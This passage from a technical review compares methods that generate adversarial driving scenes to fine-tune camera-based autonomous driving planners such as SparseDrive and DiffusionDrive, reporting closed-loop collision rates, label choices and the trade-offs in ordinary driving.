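With this copy, the software can calculate backwards from the planned path to the attacker's steering and acceleration, and adjust those commands in small steps. The main goal is to move the attacker towards the path that the copy plans, and the second is to make both cars reach the meeting point at the same time. Other goals are to keep the attacker on the road, away from other traffic and within realistic limits on steering, acceleration and jerk. The copy replans at several points along the way, so the attack accounts for this planner's likely reaction.

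A search like this tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Seyam and colleagues therefore used MAP-Elites, which sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid has five columns for the approach angle and five rows for the time gap at contact, and the best attack in a cell is the one that comes closest to the ego vehicle. For each recording, the software runs up to 60 searches of 40 adjustments each.

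The training set included only the closest attack from each recording's grid, so its 50 scenes did not have to differ in type. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats. Those on SparseDrive also included head-on threats and cars that braked in front. Seyam and colleagues attribute this difference to the planners' different weaknesses, which is plausible because the search was the same for both.

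A second grid search then keeps the attacker's path fixed and looks for ego paths that escape it. This grid runs from braking to accelerating and from left to right. The escape path with the largest clearance becomes the label. The software discards any scene that fails the solvability check and sends the rest to the image generator.

For 50 scenes, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and the rendering about 70. A search that renders every attempt would take an estimated 4,300 GPU-hours. During fine-tuning, each of the 50 scenes appears eight times among the ordinary nuScenes data.

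### How closely the copy matches the planner

Seyam and colleagues compared each copy with its planner on 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples. Their percentages fit the following counts:

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the planner's path collides | 82 | 68 |
| Samples in which the copy's path collides | 78 | 55 |
| Samples in which both collide | 47 | 37 |

When the copy collides, the planner also collides in 60% to 67% of cases, far more than the 1% to 2% expected by chance. But in almost half of the planner's collisions, the copy doesn't collide. The copy's paths also aren't especially close to the planner's. The path of SparseDrive's copy was on average 0.62 m from SparseDrive's own, about as far as SparseDrive's was from the human driver's.

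A rough copy of a planner can still be good enough for finding training scenes, because the only harm from missing a weakness is that the training set lacks scenes for it. The real SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of 50 finished attack scenes, and the real DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. The remaining scenes may still be useful for training, since their labeled trajectories stay farther from the attacker than the planner did.

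### Results on NeuroNCAP

Fine-tuning on the targeted scenes roughly halved both planners' closed-loop collision rates. The table lists the collision rates given earlier alongside the NeuroNCAP scores (out of 5) for each type of threat. All the training sets had the same number of scenes, and every training run used the same settings. The recovery scenes contain no adversary, and the scripted scenes put a stationary or oncoming vehicle on the ego vehicle's route.

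| Planner and extra scenes | Collision rate (closed loop) | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, none | 28.0% | 4.94 | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| SparseDrive, recovery | 23.8% | 5.00 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| SparseDrive, scripted | 17.9% | 4.84 | 4.13 | 4.14 |
| SparseDrive, targeted | 12.2% | 5.00 | 4.01 | 4.91 |
| DiffusionDrive, none | 37.5% | 4.81 | 3.22 | 2.85 |
| DiffusionDrive, recovery | 34.7% | 4.70 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
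| DiffusionDrive, scripted | 34.3% | 4.88 | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| DiffusionDrive, targeted | 19.2% | 4.97 | 3.86 | 4.35 |

Targeting mattered much more for DiffusionDrive than for SparseDrive. Training on simple scripted scenes alone produced almost two thirds of SparseDrive's improvement but less than a fifth of DiffusionDrive's.

Most of the gain from training on targeted scenes came against side threats. Against oncoming vehicles, SparseDrive scored slightly better after training on scripted scenes than on targeted ones, and better still (4.28) after training on Challenger-style scenes. The scores and the average collision rate imply that the SparseDrive trained on targeted scenes still crashed in roughly 27% to 35% of frontal runs.

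### Swapping the training scenes

If the attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one planner, training on those attacks should help that planner more than another. Seyam and colleagues tested this by training each planner on the scenes aimed at the other.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive collision rate (closed loop) | DiffusionDrive collision rate (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
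| Aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most when trained on its own scenes. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points with its own scenes but only 6.7 with SparseDrive's, while SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. For each planner, all three runs trained on its own scenes had better NeuroNCAP scores than all three trained on the other's. If the choice of scenes made no difference, this result would have a 1 in 20 chance of occurring for each planner.

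The reason for the difference is less certain. The attacks on DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins, so that planner may need more training on cut-ins, whether or not they were designed to attack it. Swapping sets with equal numbers of each attack type would test this. The three runs also reused the same 50 scenes, so they don't show how much the result would vary with other scenes.

Scenes aimed at a different planner seem to help no more than scripted ones. DiffusionDrive also crashed in 30.8% of runs after training on scripted scenes labeled by the same escape solver. This is a fairer baseline than the 34.3% in the table, which used labels from a different method. Against the fairer baseline, targeting lowered the collision rate by 11.6 points instead of 15.1.

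### Choosing the correct response

On the scripted NeuroNCAP scenes, training with labels for maximum braking in every case worked almost as well as training with escapes found by the solver. DiffusionDrive crashed in 33.1% of runs after training on the braking labels, 2.3 percentage points more than with the solver's labels. That difference could be random variation between training runs.

A planner that always brakes does well partly because NeuroNCAP has no cross traffic and doesn't penalise needless stops. On a real road, such a planner would obstruct traffic and risk being hit from behind.

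The best evidence on labels comes from *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes Diffusion Planner on highway scenes with cut-ins and braking cars. Diffusion Planner receives the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. The paper varies the time headway in the labels, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed. At 20 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds is a gap of 30 m.

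Each version was tested in closed loop on critical scenes and on the same scenes without the attack. A failure is an at-fault collision or a departure from the road. The last column gives the change in distance travelled as a share of the recorded driver's distance.

| Added training scenes | Failures, critical scenes | Failures, unaltered scenes | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | Baseline |
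| Unaltered scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Attacks, default label | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Attacks, label keeps a 1.5 s headway | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |

The last two rows use almost exactly the same attacks, so the headway in the label accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. The longer headway lowered the failure rate by 7.3 points, whereas adding the attacks with the default label had lowered it by only 2.8. Even that smaller gain may be overstated, since Zeng and colleagues chose many of the critical scenes because the planner trained without added scenes had failed on them. They repeated the comparison with attacks from another generator, and the longer headway again lowered the failure rate, from 28.2% to 21.7%.

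The labels for the targeted scenes maximise clearance, so a planner fine-tuned on them may crash less partly because it has learned to keep a larger distance everywhere, rather than to recognise attacks. This probably isn't the main reason for DiffusionDrive's improvement, because fine-tuning on scripted scenes with labels from the same solver helped much less.

### Recovery scenes in larger numbers

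Seyam and colleagues modelled their recovery baseline on *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), but used only 50 scenes, while *SimScale* generated up to 237,000. *SimScale* moved the ego vehicle off its recorded path, re-rendered the camera views and added a label. In one version, the label was a human path that led back towards the recording. In the other, it came from a rule-based planner that knew the exact positions of all vehicles.

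The benefit of the recovery labels leveled off earlier and at a lower level. They did better only in some tests with little data. Tian and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited variety of paths that all return to the same recording. The 50-scene baseline is therefore a fair comparison with equal resources, but its weak result doesn't show what large numbers of scenes without an adversary can achieve. In *SimScale*, generated data raised DiffusionDrive's score on a difficult NAVSIM test from 27.5 to 32.6 out of 100.

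The type of planner also affected how much varied labels helped. DiffusionDrive kept improving as Tian and colleagues added scenes labelled by the rule-based planner, but LTF, which outputs a single path, began to get worse once there were as many generated scenes as real ones. If half of the labelled paths for similar scenes go left around a car and half go right, a network with one output may learn the average, which leads straight into the car, while a planner with several candidate paths can learn both routes.

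Xie and colleagues address a related problem in RiskStage, which is that labels chosen separately for each moment of a scene could switch from braking to swerving within half a second. Their software chooses the labels for successive moments together, with as few changes of manoeuvre as possible.

### CriticalScenes

After Theocharous and colleagues added the nine anchors to SparseDrive and fine-tuned it on 100 generated and 100 real scenes, its collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The rate fell for all three types of threat, to 19.7% for stationary, 14.4% for side and 50.6% for frontal threats.

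Better detection doesn't explain the result, because perception stayed frozen and SparseDrive detected the threatening vehicle in only slightly more observations (96.7%, up from 93.5%). NeuroNCAP also uses a different rendering method from the training scenes, so the planner's gains can't come merely from adapting to one renderer.

The 28.2% is probably a little optimistic, because Theocharous and colleagues apparently chose the version of SparseDrive on the same test they used for the final result. SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after the second of five passes through the training data and then got worse. They kept the version from the second pass, and NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they report. The 24.5-point drop is far too large to come from this choice alone, but a developer would need a separate closed-loop test to know when to stop training.

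### RiskStage

Xie and colleagues used a stronger control than the other two groups. They fine-tuned UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive for equally long on redrawn ordinary scenes, which separates the effect of the adversarial scenes from that of extra training and new images. Compared with this control, training on the adversarial set lowered the open-loop collision rate on adversarial test scenes by 8.6% to 12.5% in relative terms:

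| Planner | Released version | Control | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.5% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| VAD | 20.4% | 21.4% | 19.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 18.8% | 19.1% | 16.7% |

These gains are modest, and the planners still collided on about one path in six. VAD's gain is about half as large when measured against the released version, because the control training made VAD slightly worse. The "100%" adversarial set contains some ordinary traffic, since 151 of its 700 scenes are redrawn originals.

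In closed-loop tests, the planners trained on mixtures with fewer adversarial scenes did best. Xie and colleagues ran these tests on ten nuScenes scenes in a modified HUGSIM simulator. The table shows the HD-Scores (higher is better).

| Share drawn from the adversarial set | UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
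| 75% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

Each average covers ten scenes, so one scene can change it by up to 0.1, more than any difference from the control in this table. Each version was also trained only once. It is therefore too early to conclude that 25% or 50% is the best share.

A higher HD-Score doesn't always mean fewer collisions. VAD had its best HD-Score at 50%, but its collision-avoidance component fell from 0.547 to 0.514. The score rose mainly because VAD got better at staying on the drivable area. UniAD's open-loop collision rate on adversarial scenes was lowest at 100%, but its closed-loop collision-avoidance component fell from 0.749 to 0.574.

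Xie and colleagues also ran the planners on Challenger's scenes. Compared with the control, fine-tuning on the adversarial set lowered the open-loop collision rate from 12.7% to 11.3% for UniAD, from 20.1% to 19.8% for VAD and from 5.0% to 4.1% for DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive's released version already had a rate of 4.2%, so most of its difference arose because the control training made it worse.

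This test scored every planner with the same code. The released UniAD collided on 13.8% of paths, so DiffusionDrive's lower collision rate on Challenger's scenes appears to be more than an effect of different scoring code. But on Zhou and colleagues' evasive scenes, DiffusionDrive collided on 44.8% of paths and UniAD on 23.1%.

### Repeating the attack after training

Fine-tuning changes the planner, so scenes aimed at the old version may miss the weaknesses of the new one. Seyam and colleagues attacked each planner only once. *CorrectAD* (2025) presents a method with three rounds. In each round, a vision-language model describes why the planner failed, and the software looks for similar layouts in the training data and generates new video from them. UniAD's average open-loop collision rate on ordinary nuScenes scenes fell from 0.31% to 0.26% after the first round, 0.22% after the second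 and 0.19% after the third. The total reduction is about seven of 6,019 paths, and the nuScenes results include no closed-loop test.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues for an adversary that learns throughout training. The adversary proposes several paths, and the software estimates how well the planner's most recent drives would have scored against each. The adversary then learns to prefer the paths that lower this score the most. Because the score also covers progress and staying on the road, the adversary can find failures other than collisions.

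Training can also become unstable when the adversary keeps changing. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a planner that uses traffic data without images. Either the planner and adversary took turns learning, or the adversary learned first and stayed fixed while the planner trained. The fixed adversary gave a better score on difficult scenes (80.05 compared with 78.30 out of 100) and needed less than half the computation. With turn-taking, one of three training runs failed. The two papers share two authors, Wei Ma and Jian Sun. Neither paper establishes whether a second round of attacks would help a camera-based planner.

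### The price in ordinary driving

Fine-tuning can make a planner safer in emergencies but worse in calm traffic. The table shows open-loop results on ordinary nuScenes scenes, averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

| Planner and training scenes | L2 error before | L2 error after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, targeted | 0.61 m | 0.67 m | 0.09% | 0.09% |
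| DiffusionDrive, targeted | 0.57 m | 0.58 m | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| SparseDrive, CriticalScenes | 0.61 m | 1.09 m | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| UniAD, CriticalScenes | 1.27 m | 1.25 m | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The targeted scenes added at most 0.06 m to the L2 error. CriticalScenes added 0.48 m for SparseDrive, whose error at 3 seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m. UniAD trained on the same number of generated and real scenes without getting worse, so the scenes don't always cause this loss. SparseDrive's new anchors and the large share of generated data may each have contributed. RiskStage's adversarial set caused no such loss in open-loop tests, where all three planners collided slightly less often on ordinary scenes than their controls did.

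L2 error doesn't show whether a planner has become too cautious. To find out, testers need to measure how far the car gets, as Zeng and colleagues did, and how often it brakes unnecessarily. Neither Seyam and colleagues nor Theocharous and colleagues report either measure, so part of their closed-loop improvement could come from slower driving.

A planner can become more robust without losing much performance in ordinary traffic. Nie and colleagues penalized their planner during training when it drove worse in ordinary traffic than its original version or planned very differently from it. With the penalty, it scored 90.71 on ordinary test scenes, slightly above the original planner's 90.04, compared with 88.60 without the penalty. The penalty barely lowered the score on difficult scenes, from 80.20 to 80.05. Mixing ordinary scenes into the training serves the same purpose but doesn't explicitly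 limit how much performance in ordinary traffic can drop.

### Oncoming cars, pedestrians and second attackers

Closed-loop evidence for camera-based planners comes from only four planners, UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, all tested on nuScenes streets. Each generated training scene has only one adversarial vehicle. Nie and colleagues trained against up to two adversarial vehicles at once, but without camera images.

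None of the three camera-based training sets includes a pedestrian or cyclist as the threat. The recipe may work less well for pedestrians and cyclists, because pedestrians are smaller than cars and can change direction within a step. If the planner often fails to detect them in time, freezing perception would be the wrong choice.

Oncoming vehicles remain the hardest threat after fine-tuning, and more examples don't seem to be enough. In CriticalScenes, 75 of the 100 training scenes were head-on, yet SparseDrive still crashed in half of the frontal runs and UniAD did slightly worse than before fine-tuning. This may be because the planner has to start steering while the other car is still far away and its path is hard to forecast. Seyam and colleagues switched off the training loss for forecasts and trained only on the planned path. Switching that loss back on for the adversarial vehicle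 would show whether better forecasts prevent some of these crashes.
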